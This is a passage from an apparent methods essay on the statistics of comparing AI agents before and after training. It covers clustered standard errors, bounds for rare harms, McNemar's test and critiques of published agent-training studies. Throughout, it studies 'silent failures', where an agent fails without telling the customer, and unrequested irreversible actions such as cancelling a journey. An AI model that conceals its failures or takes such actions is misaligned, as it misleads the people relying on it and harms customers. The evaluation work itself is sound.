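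A fixed rule such as "five runs" cannot replace estimating these quantities. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, had agents use specialised scientific models under many configurations, with five runs each. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations explained 46% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained the rest. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that about five runs are enough, on average, to tell configurations apart. Their main experiments cover only four tasks, so this result gives little guidance on how many tasks a study needs.

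### Why 500 runs may count as 167

Researchers who run 100 tasks five times have 500 results but only 100 independent tasks. The runs of one task resemble one another, because an easy task tends to succeed every time and a hard one tends to fail. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. They measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks).

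An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0 means that knowing the task doesn't help predict the result, and an ICC of 1 means that every run of a task ends the same way. With *K* runs per task, treating the runs as independent understates the variance of an agent's success rate by a factor of 1 + (*K* − 1) × ICC. Suppose the airline's control agent succeeds 60% of the time, with a variance of 0.12 between tasks and 0.12 within them. Its ICC is 0.5, so with five runs per task the factor is 3, and 500 runs give only as much precision as about 167 independent ones. The correct standard error is 3.8 percentage points, but treating the runs as independent gives 2.2.

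The mistake is common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The paper also compares a model with itself, which is a useful safeguard. If the airline's analysis often finds a significant difference between two sets of runs by the control agent, there is something wrong with the analysis. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, handles both paired tasks and repeated runs with standard methods, so the correct calculation takes little extra work.

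Tasks can also form clusters. Miller found that the standard error on a reading test tripled when the calculation accounted for questions that shared a passage. Booking requests written from the same template pose the same problem, as did the three task families in Gupta's study of recovery advice.

The ICC is less useful for ranking agents, because it can rise even when results vary more from run to run. Mustahsan and colleagues argue that an accuracy gain is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises, and they take GPT-5's higher ICC on the hardest questions in GAIA as a sign that it is more consistent than GPT-4o. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 44.2% and an ICC of 0.63, compared with 6.6% and 0.30 for GPT-4o. From these figures, we can estimate that the variance within questions was about 0.09 for GPT-5 and 0.04 for GPT-4o, which varied less because it nearly always failed. GPT-5 still had the higher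 ICC because the variance between questions grew even more.

### From runs to tasks to kinds of work

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) extend this reasoning to runs grouped into tasks and tasks grouped into scenarios, such as retail or banking. At each level, the variance of the average comes partly from real differences between the units and partly from imperfect measurement of each unit. Adding runs reduces only the variance from imperfect measurement.

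In a simulation of 20 tasks, each attempted 20 times, the average success rate is 48% whichever way it is calculated. Treating all 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points, while accounting for the grouping of runs by task gives 7.3 points.

On the 507 business tasks from *One Success Isn't Reliability*, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 9.3 points in booking, 8.6 in insurance, 8.8 in consulting, 3.9 in retail and 14.5 in banking after reinforcement learning. The reported standard errors for these gains are about one point, which is what run-to-run noise alone would produce with 20 runs per task, so they apply only to these particular tasks.

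The uncertainty in the average gain of 9.0 points depends on what the researchers want to claim. For these 507 tasks, the reported errors imply a 95% interval of about 8.1 to 10.0. For other scenarios of the same general kind, the only independent observations are the gains in the five scenarios, and the interval widens to about 4.4 to 13.7. The wider interval still assumes that the five scenarios resemble a random sample of business work.

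### One trained agent is not a training method

The comparison also included only one trained model. The result of reinforcement learning depends on chance factors, such as the order of the tasks and the actions the agent tries. A second training run with another seed would produce a somewhat different agent, and further tests of the first agent can't show how different it would be.

Suppose the true success rates of agents trained by the same method have a standard deviation of three points. Training one agent per method then adds a standard error of 4.2 points to the comparison between methods, more than the 3.0 points from 100 tasks and five runs. Training three agents per method reduces the added error to 2.4 points. Developers who train only one agent per method can't estimate the standard deviation between agents, so they have no valid standard error for a claim about the method.

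In Sakib's study of shared fault schedules, the lead on trained faults ranged from 1.0 to 10.2 points across three training seeds, so a team that trained with only one seed might have reported either figure. A 95% interval for the average lead, based on the three differences, is −6.6 to +16.7 points.

One trained agent is enough if the claim is about that agent. Suppose an airline plans to deploy a particular agent that was trained on timeouts. The developers can show that it beats the one now in service, but they can't conclude that training on timeouts would help another airline, or help again when they retrain next year. If they trained several agents and kept the best, they also need to evaluate it on new test runs.

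### Harms that never appear in the test

Suppose the new agent never cancels a customer's journey home in 100 test runs. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual formula then gives a standard error of zero. The true rate may still be above zero. A better approach is to find the highest rate that would leave at least a 5% chance of seeing no cancellations. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, that chance is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* = 3.0%. This is the upper 95% bound. For *n* runs with no cancellations, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

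If 10,000 requests hit a timeout each month, a rate of 3% would mean 300 cancelled journeys. To lower the bound to 0.1%, or ten a month, the developers would need about 3,000 independent runs with no cancellations.

Repeating tasks helps less than it seems to. Suppose the 100 runs are 20 requests run five times each, and whether the agent cancels the journey depends entirely on the request. Then there are only 20 independent observations, and the bound is 14%.

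Comparing rare harms between two agents takes even more runs. If neither agent has a cancellation in 100 runs, the new one could still be worse by up to about three percentage points. Detecting an increase from 0.1% to 0.2% with 80% probability would take about 23,500 independent runs per agent. The developers are unlikely to manage that many, so they should report the bound and state that the study can't rule out a doubling. They can also test situations that make the harm more likely, such as cancelled connections, but the rate in those tests won't match the rate in ordinary service.

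More common harms can also determine the size of the study. If the true rate of silent failures stays at 4%, the developers need about 1,500 independent runs per arm for an 80% chance of meeting their two-point margin. Detecting a ten-point gain in success takes only 220 tasks, each attempted once.

### Many outcomes and early looks

The more outcomes the developers test, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. If training changed nothing and they ran ten independent tests at the 5% level, they would have a 40% chance of at least one false finding. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the ten results would have to be significant at the 0.5% level.

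Milletarì and Kundu tested each of the 507 tasks separately and found 164 with a significant change between the two models. If training had changed nothing, about 25 tasks would have shown a significant change by chance. Most of the 164 changes are therefore probably real, but nobody can tell from this test alone which ones.

The developers would need to correct for multiple tests if they planned to announce an improvement when any of ten measures rose. Their written claim instead requires the agent to pass every test, on success and on each harm, so extra tests make a false claim less likely, but they also make a good agent more likely to fail. With six independent tests for harm, each with an 80% chance of passing, an agent that deserves to pass them all does so only 26% of the time. The developers also shouldn't use a correction when looking for signs of new harm, because it makes harm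 harder to detect. It is better to list every suspicious increase and repeat the test for those.

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good is another form of multiple testing. Suppose the two agents are equally good, and the developers plan 500 runs per arm but test for a difference after every 100. If they stop at the first result that is significant at the 5% level, their chance of declaring a false difference is about 14%. The reported gain will also tend to be too large, because they stopped when one arm was ahead by chance.

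Researchers can avoid raising the chance of a false difference by fixing the number of runs in advance and analysing the results once. If runs are expensive, they can instead plan to analyse the results five times as runs accumulate, using a significance threshold of about 1.6% each time, which keeps the overall chance of a false difference near 5%. Stopping early because the money ran out doesn't raise this chance, provided the results didn't influence the decision to stop.

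## Comparing the whole distribution of outcomes

The airline's developers now have graded runs from the agent before and after training. A success rate only separates successes from failures, so it counts the failure the same whether a customer hears "I couldn't change your flight" or turns up at the airport on the wrong day. To see whether errors have moved, the developers also have to sort the failures by type and compare each task's outcome under the old and new agents.

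### Choosing the outcome classes

Every run should belong to exactly one class, so that a fall in one class has to appear as a rise in another and developers can see where the errors went. Overlapping labels don't guarantee this, because a run can lose one label without gaining another. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models in environments with hazards such as faults and planted instructions, and gives the share of runs that showed each of seven failure modes. When several hazards occurred together, these shares added up to 195%, so the average run showed about two modes. Such figures still help with diagnosis.

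For the airline, four questions asked in a fixed order give each run one class:

1. Did the agent make a change that nobody requested and that staff can't easily reverse, such as cancelling the journey home? If so, the run is a harmful action.
2. If not, does the customer have the right flight, one fee and no other changes? If so, it is a success.
3. If not, did the agent say plainly that it hadn't made the change or couldn't confirm it? If so, it is an honest failure.
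4. Any other run is a silent failure.

Harm comes first because a run can reach its goal and still do damage. The safety audit in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and they could go unnoticed when a run passed.

The fourth question puts unclear messages in the worse class. About a fifth of the failures in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* were ambiguous in this way. If the airline's developers excluded these runs, training that only made the agent vaguer would seem to reduce silent failures. Runs cut off at the tool-call limit have their own class, but none occur in the example below.

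These rules belong in the claim that the developers write before the runs, along with a decision on whether phrases such as "the change should have gone through" count as honest reports. Counting them as honest could hide a rise in silent failures.

### Following each task from the old agent to the new one

Suppose both agents attempt the same 200 requests once each, with the same fault schedules. Success rises from 50% to 60%, but silent failures also rise, from 15% to 21%. Each row of this table takes the requests that had one outcome before training and shows their outcomes after training.

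| Before training | After: success | After: honest failure | After: silent failure | After: harmful action | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 88 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 100 |
| Honest failure | 22 | 24 | 13 | 1 | 60 |
| Silent failure | 8 | 3 | 18 | 1 | 30 |
| Harmful action | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total after** | 120 | 30 | 42 | 8 | 200 |

The 135 requests on the diagonal ended the same way both times. Thirty-two requests went from failure to success (22 + 8 + 2), and 12 went from success to failure (2 + 9 + 1). The other 21 failed both times but in different ways.

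The table also shows that most of the 12 additional silent failures came from requests that the old agent had also failed but reported honestly. Thirteen honest failures became silent and three silent ones became honest, a net increase of ten. Movement between silent failures and successes added a net one, as did movement between silent failures and harmful actions.

The totals alone can't show this, because they would be the same if every earlier success had stayed a success and only 32 requests, rather than 65, had changed class.

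Researchers can publish how many tasks a new version of an agent fixes and how many it breaks, even when the tasks are confidential. *ChromaFlow* (2026) did so for a version of its agent meant to recover better from errors. Of 53 tasks, the new version solved four that the old version had failed and failed six that the old version had solved.

### McNemar's test

If training hadn't changed the overall success rate, a request whose result changed would be as likely to get better as to get worse. McNemar's test asks how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. With *f* fixes and *b* breaks, the usual version calculates

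*z* = (*f* − *b*) / √(*f* + *b*)

and compares it with a normal distribution. The 32 fixes and 12 breaks give *z* = 20/√44, or about 3.0, and a *p*-value of about 0.003. The 156 requests with the same verdict both times don't enter the formula. They do matter for the size of the gain, which is 20/200, or ten percentage points, with a 95% interval of about +3.6 to +16.4.

The same test works for any class. For example, 24 requests became silent failures and 12 stopped being so. An exact calculation, which assumes each of these 36 changes was equally likely to go in either direction, gives *p* = 0.065, while the formula above gives 0.046.

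The exact test is too cautious. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test's false positive rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it misses real differences. The usual formula's rate sometimes exceeded 5%, but never 5.4%. The paper recommends the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact *p*-value and whose false positive rate never exceeded 5% in these scenarios. For the silent failures, it gives a *p*-value of 0.047.

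The developers have to choose a version of the test beforehand, since here the choice determines whether the p-value falls below 0.05. But it should make little difference to their conclusion. The estimated rise in silent failures is six points, with a 95% interval from about +0.2 to +11.8. If they had registered the exact test and reported that silent failures "did not change significantly", many readers would think silent failures had stayed the same, although the data are compatible with a rise of more than ten points. The developers' own claim allows a rise of less than two points, and this result does not support it because the interval extends far above that limit.

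*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) handles a similar result well. In one comparison, six tasks improved and none got worse, which gives an exact *p*-value of 0.031. After correction for four tests, none of the comparisons was significant. The paper concludes that the lack of significance "leaves uncertainty rather than establishing equivalence".

McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) compared two conditions across 360 pairs of agent configuration and task, and found 52 changes from success to failure and 20 from failure to success. The test would give a highly significant result, but the configurations all attempted the same tasks, and three tasks accounted for 19 of the 52 losses. The paper therefore reports the counts without a significance test.

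### Changes that occur without any training

*After the Fix* (2026) gives the probability that, in two independent runs of the same agent on a task, one succeeds and the other fails. This probability is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's chance of success on the task. If *p* is 80%, it is 32%.

Some, and possibly all, of the 12 breaks in the airline's table are therefore due to chance. Suppose training raised the chance of success from 50% to 60% on every request. No request would have got worse, yet a single run of each agent would show a break on 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of requests, or about 40 of 200, along with about 60 fixes. More generally, Zhang notes that counts of paired gains and losses don't give the share of tasks whose expected outcome got worse. McNemar's test is still valid here because it tests whether the overall success rates differ, not whether any particular request changed.

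The developers can measure the effect of chance by comparing two sets of runs by the old agent, as with the earlier table of tasks always, sometimes or never solved. Here, both sets use the same requests and fault schedules. The right-hand column below gives invented results.

| Change | Old agent, then new agent | Old agent, then old agent again |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to success | 32 | 15 |
| Success to failure | 12 | 13 |
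| Honest to silent failure | 13 | 5 |
| Silent to honest failure | 3 | 4 |

When rerun, the old agent failed on 13 requests it had previously completed, so the developers have no evidence that training broke any successes. The 32 fixes are well above the 15 that occurred by chance. The 13 honest failures that turned silent also stand out, but the counts are small and the developers noticed this change only after seeing the table, so they should confirm it on new requests.

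To learn which tasks changed, a study needs several runs of each. It can then count a task as solved only if every run succeeds and compare these counts with McNemar's test, but this misses a task that goes from one success in three runs to two. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore added a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks tasks by how much their number of successes changed and compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses. When they gave the model Kimi 2.5 clearer instructions, the net gain of nine tasks solved in every run was not significant, but the average gain of 0.14 successes per task was.

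Even eight runs per task leave a lot of noise. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, to fix bugs in several coding harnesses. Between the first and last pass through the data, the solve rate in one harness rose on 1,135 training tasks and fell on 471. The median fall was 0.125, or one run in eight, so Du and colleagues describe these as observed changes and don't claim that the model forgot how to solve 471 tasks.

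### Putting a cost on each kind of failure

The airline's new agent has more successes, fewer honest failures, more silent failures and slightly fewer harmful actions. Assigning a cost to each kind of failure is one way to decide whether the new agent is better overall. Suppose an honest failure costs the airline 1 unit (a phone call to staff), a silent failure 5 and a harmful action 20.

| Outcome | Cost of each | Total before | Total after |
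|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | 1 | 60 | 30 |
| Silent failure | 5 | 150 | 210 |
| Harmful action | 20 | 200 | 160 |
| **All failures** | | 410 | 400 |

The number of failures fell by 20%, but their total cost fell by only 2.4%.

The result also depends on the chosen costs. If a silent failure costs *c*, the change in total cost is

−30 + 12*c* − 40 = 12*c* − 70,

which is negative only if *c* is below about 5.8. An airline that puts the cost at 6 should conclude that the new agent is slightly worse. The −40 in the formula comes from there being two fewer harmful actions, which could easily be chance. With no change in harmful actions, the total cost would have risen by 30.

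Even if everyone agreed on how to score the severity of each outcome, 200 requests would be too few to show whether total severity rose or fell. The 95% interval for the change, calculated from the differences on individual requests, runs from about −123 to +103. Because harmful outcomes have high severity scores, eight requests account for nearly four fifths of the variance. Five changed from harmful to another outcome, and three changed the other way.

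The developers should agree on the costs with the airline before the test and then report the total for a range of values. They should also publish the counts, so that another airline can apply its own costs.

### When the exact costs don't matter

Sometimes one agent is better no matter how much weight each failure gets, as long as people agree on which failures are worse. To check for this, the developers take each class of outcome and count how many runs ended at least that badly.

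| Runs that ended in | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 100 | 80 |
| A silent failure or harmful action | 40 | 50 |
| A harmful action | 10 | 8 |

If none of these counts had risen and at least one had fallen, the new agent would dominate the old one, meaning that its total cost would be lower for any costs that increase with severity. Let *N*₁, *N*₂ and *N*₃ be the counts from top to bottom, and let *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ be the costs of an honest failure, a silent failure and a harmful action. Every failure costs at least *c*₁, every silent failure or harmful action adds *c*₂ − *c*₁, and every harmful action adds a further *c*₃ − *c*₂. The total is therefore

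*c*₁*N*₁ + (*c*₂ − *c*₁)*N*₂ + (*c*₃ − *c*₂)*N*₃.

No multiplier is negative, so the total can rise only if at least one count rises. With the costs above, the formula gives 100 + 4 × 40 + 15 × 10 = 410 before training and 80 + 4 × 50 + 15 × 8 = 400 after, as in the earlier table.

The new agent doesn't dominate, because the middle count rose from 40 to 50. If the 12 additional silent failures had been honest failures, the after column would read 80, 38 and 8. The new agent would then dominate, and the comparison wouldn't depend on whether a silent failure is weighted 5 or 6.

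When two agents make different kinds of mistakes, often neither dominates the other. Dominance compares totals, so some customers may still do worse with the dominant agent. Each count is an estimate, so a study that claims dominance needs an interval for each of the three differences.

### Why shares of failures mislead

In the airline's example, silent failures rise from 30% of failures (30 of 100) to 52.5% (42 of 80), partly because the total number of failures fell. The share can rise even when silent failures become rarer. Both alternatives below start from the same 200 requests.

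| | Before | Alternative A | Alternative B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failures | 60 | 20 | 96 |
| Silent failures | 30 | 24 | 36 |
| Harmful actions | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Silent failures as a share of all failures | 30% | 48% | 26% |

Alternative A has fewer failures of every kind, so it dominates the old agent, yet the share of its failures that are silent rises from 30% to 48%. In alternative B, the agent gives up on many more requests. Silent failures rise by a fifth, but their share falls because there are many more honest failures. Someone who looked only at the share would choose B over A.

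*Confident and Wrong* (2026) uses a measure of this kind. The study ran coding agents five times on each of 50 tasks. Its "silent semantic failure rate" is the share of an agent's failed runs that come from tasks on which the agent submitted a wrong solution all five times. GPT-5 had 19 such tasks, which account for 95 failed runs. If it also had 55 failed runs on other tasks, the rate would be 63%. Fixing 35 of those 55 runs would raise the rate to 83%, even though no task had got worse. The rate is useful for describing how one agent fails, but it is a poor way to compare two agents.

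Dividing by all runs, as Rodrigues and colleagues do for their silent failure rate, avoids the problem.

### Sorting failures by cause

The four outcome classes show how a run ended but not why. To learn why runs fail, researchers sort failures into more detailed categories, and the level of detail affects what a comparison can reveal.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of sorting the same 961 failures. One used eight fixed categories, such as incomplete work and instruction violations. In the other, software grouped failures with similar explanations and described each group. The software spread the 264 failures in the incomplete work category over 163 groups. One of the study's group descriptions covers agents that plan a call but never make it, and another covers agents that keep researching and never create the required file. If training replaced the first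 habit with the second, the count of incomplete work would stay the same.

The number of groups that automatic grouping produces depends on a setting, which is how much more similar a group's members must be to each other than to failures outside it. The software splits any group that falls short. With no minimum, the 961 failures formed 23 groups, one of which held 650 failures. With a strict minimum, they formed 665 groups, and only 38 of those held more than one failure. In the main analysis of 1,244 failures, 64% of the groups contained a single failure. A claim that training reduced the number of ways an agent fails would therefore mean little unless readers knew the setting.

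The number of groups also depends on how many failures the researchers collected. Huang and colleagues found 35 groups among 72 failures from GLM-5, and 6 groups among 11 failures from its successor, GLM-5.2. They warn that their searches for failures adapt to each agent and so are not matched comparisons. For a fair comparison, they replayed the same tasks with each agent. Seven results differed between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, six in one direction and one in the other (exact *p* = 0.13).

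They also tested their explanations of failures by building new tasks that kept the suspected cause and changed everything else. They tested 94 explanations on at least three new tasks each. For 20 of them, the failure recurred on at least two thirds of the tasks; for 26 it recurred less often, and for 48 it never recurred. So a plausible explanation of one failed run is weak evidence that the agent tends to fail the same way on other tasks.

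The airline's developers could use automatic grouping to look for new kinds of failure, as long as they pool the failures of both agents and hide which agent each came from. They would then keep the description of each group fixed and count how often it applies in new runs.

### Skills that remove some failures and add others

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, looked directly for failures that an intervention fixed and failures that it introduced. They compared three runs of each task: one with no help, one with cleaned-up records of earlier runs, and one with a skill, which is a short file of instructions that a model wrote from the same records. A model judge assigned each run to one of 12 categories and noted which failures each kind of help had fixed or introduced. The table covers 528 sets of three runs and combines the categories into three groups.

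| | No help | Earlier records | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 312 | 294 | 326 |
| Execution or verification failure | 197 | 176 | 124 |
| Misused or ignored guidance, or an external limit | 19 | 58 | 78 |

With a skill, execution and verification failures fell by 73, but failures in the last row rose by 59. Failures caused by the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, while misapplied or ignored guidance rose from 0.8% to 10.0%. The success rate rose by only 2.8 points, with an interval of −2.3 to +8.0. Skills greatly changed how agents fail, which the success rate alone doesn't show.

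These totals don't prove that skills caused the new failures. An agent without a skill can't misapply one, so failures from misapplied guidance were bound to increase when skills were added, and some of those runs might have failed for another reason without the skill. To find out, we would need to know how many of those runs were on tasks that the agent had solved without one.

Some of the labels also appear to be wrong. A person checked that the 12 categories fit the behaviour they were based on, but only a model labelled the 528 sets, and it classified 10.4% of the unaided runs as successes guided by a skill. The interval treats the 528 sets as independent, but they cover only 88 tasks, each with six versions of the records and skills, and the unaided run for each task appears to be the same in all six sets. The interval is therefore probably too narrow.

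### LEGO-RL: more checking, little more recovery

Du and colleagues sorted every validation run into non-overlapping classes, which few training studies do. The table shows the number of tasks in each class at the start and end of training, converted from percentages. Both sets of numbers cover the same 500 bug-fixing tasks in one harness, with one run per task.

| Result | Start of training | End of training |
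|---|---|---|
| Fixed the bug | 319 | 343 |
| Edited the right file without fixing the bug | 131 | 109 |
| Edited the wrong file | 32 | 15 |
| Used up its budget repeating itself | 8 | 27 |
| Made no edit | 8 | 4 |
| Environment or grader failure | 2 | 2 |

The improvement is probably real, since 24 more tasks succeeded and most kinds of failure became rarer. But runs that got stuck repeating themselves more than tripled, rising by 19, while the other three kinds of agent failure fell by 43 in total. Du and colleagues inferred that a run was stuck from its repeated actions, so this class is less certain than those based on which files the agent edited. The classes also don't record whether the agent claimed success, so the table can't show whether silent failures rose or fell.

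The training runs show what the agent learned to do differently. Du and colleagues compared 420 trajectories from the start of training with 420 from the end.

| Behaviour | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Rereads a file after editing it | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Runs the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Reproduces the bug before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Solves the task despite a failed command | 63.9% | 66.8% |

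The agent checked its work much more often, but it recovered from failed commands only slightly more often. Even if every trajectory had contained a failed command, the 95% interval for the 2.9-point gain in recovery would run from about −3.5 to +9.3, so there may have been no gain. Du and colleagues conclude that training changed checking more than recovery.

The recovery figures also come from different sets of runs. By the end of training, the agent took 78% more turns per task, so there were more chances for a command to fail. Some of the later failures may have hardly affected the task. Du and colleagues do not claim that their agent became more robust to faults.

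## Judging two published claims of improvement by these standards

Readers of a published study can often tell from its text and appendices which explanations of a gain remain open, even though they can't add a control arm or rerun the agents. Two training studies from 2026 are good test cases. NoisyAgent, published in May, trained agents with injected faults and tested them under similar ones. A coding study published in October injected no faults, but tested whether an agent's new skills carried over to unfamiliar benchmarks.

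### NoisyAgent: training with unreliable tools and unclear requests

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) use "noise" to mean both tool faults and awkward user requests. During training, their agent makes many attempts at each task, at first without noise. Later, a language model disturbs up to half of the attempts by making the user's request vague or contradictory, or by altering what the tools return. To decide which attempts to reinforce, NoisyAgent compares each attempt only with others of the same kind, clean or noisy. Like Sakib's shared schedules, this reduces the risk of rewarding luck.

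The amount of noise depends on the gap

Δ = success in clean attempts − success in noisy attempts.

When the gap for a type of noise falls below five percentage points, that noise becomes more frequent and more severe.

Most of the gain on noisy delivery tasks depended on mixing clean and noisy attempts in training. Qwen3-8B, a small model, succeeded 21.5% of the time with the full method, 13.3% when every training attempt was noisy, and 11.8% without training. Frequent tool failures may have left too few successes to learn from, which is how Wu and colleagues explain a similar loss.

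The noisy tests come from *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adds noise to customer-service tasks from τ²-bench and to delivery, shop and travel tasks from VitaBench. The table shows three of the six domains for Qwen3-8B. NoisyAgent builds on the reinforcement learning method GSPO, so the GSPO agent serves as the clean-trained control.

| Success rate | Untrained | GSPO | NoisyAgent |
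|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, noisy | 24.1% | 31.8% | 36.4% |
| Retail, clean | 35.3% | 46.5% | 47.6% |
| Airline, noisy | 23.0% | 32.5% | 38.0% |
| Airline, clean | 27.0% | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| Delivery, noisy | 11.8% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Delivery, clean | 13.8% | 21.3% | 22.3% |

On noisy retail tasks, ordinary training accounts for 7.7 of the 12.3 points gained, and adding noise to training accounts for the other 4.6. Readers can separate the two effects only because Chen and colleagues trained proper baselines. They also tested two model sizes, ran every test four times and reported results both with and without noise. NoisyAgent beat GSPO in all six domains at both sizes under both conditions.

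Across the 578 tasks implied by the published percentages, the small NoisyAgent leads GSPO by 3.7 points with noise and 1.2 without. If results vary between tasks and runs as much as in the airline's worked example, each lead has a 95% interval of about ±2.6 points. The lead with noise is then unlikely to be due to the chance selection of tasks and runs. The lead without noise could be, but NoisyAgent is unlikely to be two or more points worse than GSPO on clean tasks. That is a good result, since Sakib's agents lost two to three points on clean tasks after fault training.

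### How closely the test resembles the training

The benchmark has five types of tool noise: failed calls, incomplete results, wrong facts, misleading hints and redundant data. NoisyAgent trained on close counterparts of all five. It also trained on ambiguous, inconsistent and redundant user requests. The appendix adds "out-of-scope" requests, which may resemble the benchmark's requests that probe the agent's limits. Of the benchmark's noise types, only requests that drift off topic are clearly absent from the training.

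The wording of the noise probably differed between training and test, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct generated the training noise, while Wang and colleagues tuned their noise instructions to lower the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible. So the test covers mostly new examples of familiar faults, and the result provides little evidence about held-out fault types.

The *NoisyAgent* paper gives only averages across types of noise. A breakdown by type would help, because the types differ greatly in severity. In *AgentNoiseBench*, GPT-4.1's retail success rate was 26.8% with failed tool calls and 66.8% with redundant data. Several people worked on both papers, so the team knows how to produce such a breakdown. *CrossEnv* (2026) is a better model in this respect because it reports gains separately for combinations of environments that appeared in training and combinations that didn't.

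It is also unclear whether the agents trained on the test tasks. The main text says the training tasks came from newly synthesised environments, but the appendix lists τ²-bench and VitaBench, which were also used for testing. The two accounts also differ on the number of attempts per task (64 or 32) and on which model simulated the user, so one may describe an older version of the experiment. If the appendix is right, all the trained agents had the same exposure to the test benchmarks, which makes the comparison between them fairer, but the benefit of noise training might still depend on familiar tasks.

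A related experiment makes this less likely to explain the whole gain. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the same company, Meituan, compares training a 560-billion-parameter model in synthetic tool-use environments with and without noise. Training with noise raised success from 13.3% to 20.5% on noisy VitaBench tasks and from 62.2% to 67.1% on noisy τ²-bench tasks. Scores on the tasks without noise rose by about one point.

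### What else could explain NoisyAgent's lead

On noisy retail tasks, NoisyAgent made 11.4 tool calls per run, compared with 13.7 for GSPO. If every call is equally likely to go wrong, NoisyAgent encountered about 17% fewer faults. Part of what it learned may be to avoid needless calls, which is a different skill from recovering from a fault.

NoisyAgent also wrote nearly twice as much to the user (4,248 tokens against 2,180), with about the same amount of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 evaluated the runs, and longer messages can sway a model judge. Chen and colleagues don't report the judge's error rate for each agent, or how much of the τ²-bench score came from the database rather than the judge.

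The four repeats test the same trained agent. The twelve comparisons with GSPO come from only two pairs of trained agents, one pair for each model size, so another training seed might give a noticeably different lead. Each training run took three to five days on 32 or 64 GPUs, so the lack of extra seeds is understandable. The team also tested the agents on clean and noisy tasks every five steps of a 100-step training run, but doesn't state whether the published results come from the last version or the best one.

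The biggest gap is in the analysis of failures. The paper examines 23 retail tasks that the untrained model failed and NoisyAgent solved under noise. In 78% of them, the untrained model had gathered the right information but never took the final action, such as processing a return. NoisyAgent may therefore have become more likely to act. That helps when the information is right, but after a misleading tool result, NoisyAgent could issue a wrong refund where the untrained model would have failed without acting. The paper doesn't show whether this happened, because it doesn't sort the failures or examine tasks that NoisyAgent newly failed.

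The evidence indicates that these two NoisyAgent models succeeded more often than their clean-trained counterparts under noise like that in training, with little or no loss on clean tasks. It doesn't show that they handle unfamiliar faults better or that their remaining failures are no worse.

| Explanation still open | Cheapest extra analysis | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The gain is limited to familiar noise | Report results by noise type, especially topic drift | Stored trajectories |
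| | Test a new tool fault, such as a timeout that hides a completed change | New runs |
| NoisyAgent met fewer faults | Count the faults in each run | Stored trajectories |
| The gain depends on familiar tasks | Rescore only the test tasks absent from training | Stored results and the training list |
| The judge favoured longer messages | Check final databases, and regrade a blind sample from each arm | Stored trajectories |
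| Failures became more harmful | Follow each task's outcome from GSPO to NoisyAgent | Stored trajectories |
| The team picked the best version on the test | Report the final version of each agent | Stored test results |
| One training run was lucky | Train more small agents by both methods | New training |

### A coding agent that improved on six benchmarks

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts at their company, Surge AI. The agent had to change an existing program in 1,000 of the tasks and worked in a command-line environment in the other 700.

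The reward was the share of requested checks the agent passed, but it fell to zero if the agent broke any test of existing behaviour. An agent that met 3 of 12 requirements earned 0.25, while one that met all 12 but broke an existing test earned nothing. This removes one way to redistribute errors, at least where the tests cover the existing behaviour.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain in points (95% interval) |
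|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 439 of 731 | 474 of 731 | 4.7 (−0.2 to +9.7) |
| DeepSWE | 30 of 113 | 49 of 113 | 16.8 (+4.4 to +28.5) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 60 of 89 | 73 of 89 | 14.6 (+1.8 to +26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1 of 74 | 8 of 66 | 10.7 (+2.5 to +20.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0 of 66 | 5 of 66 | 7.6 (+0.6 to +16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 20.0 (−3.2 to +42.3) |

Much of this study is careful. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen fixed the final version in advance, tuned nothing on the benchmarks and reported every benchmark they tried. They found no overlap between training and test tasks, and four of the benchmarks appeared after they had collected the training data. For DeepSWE, they used a public baseline of 31.0% instead of the 26.5% they had measured themselves, which reduced their headline gain to 12.4 points. They also disclose that eight Terminal-Bench 3 runs went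 unscored because of harness problems, and that counting these as failures lowers the gain to 9.4 points.

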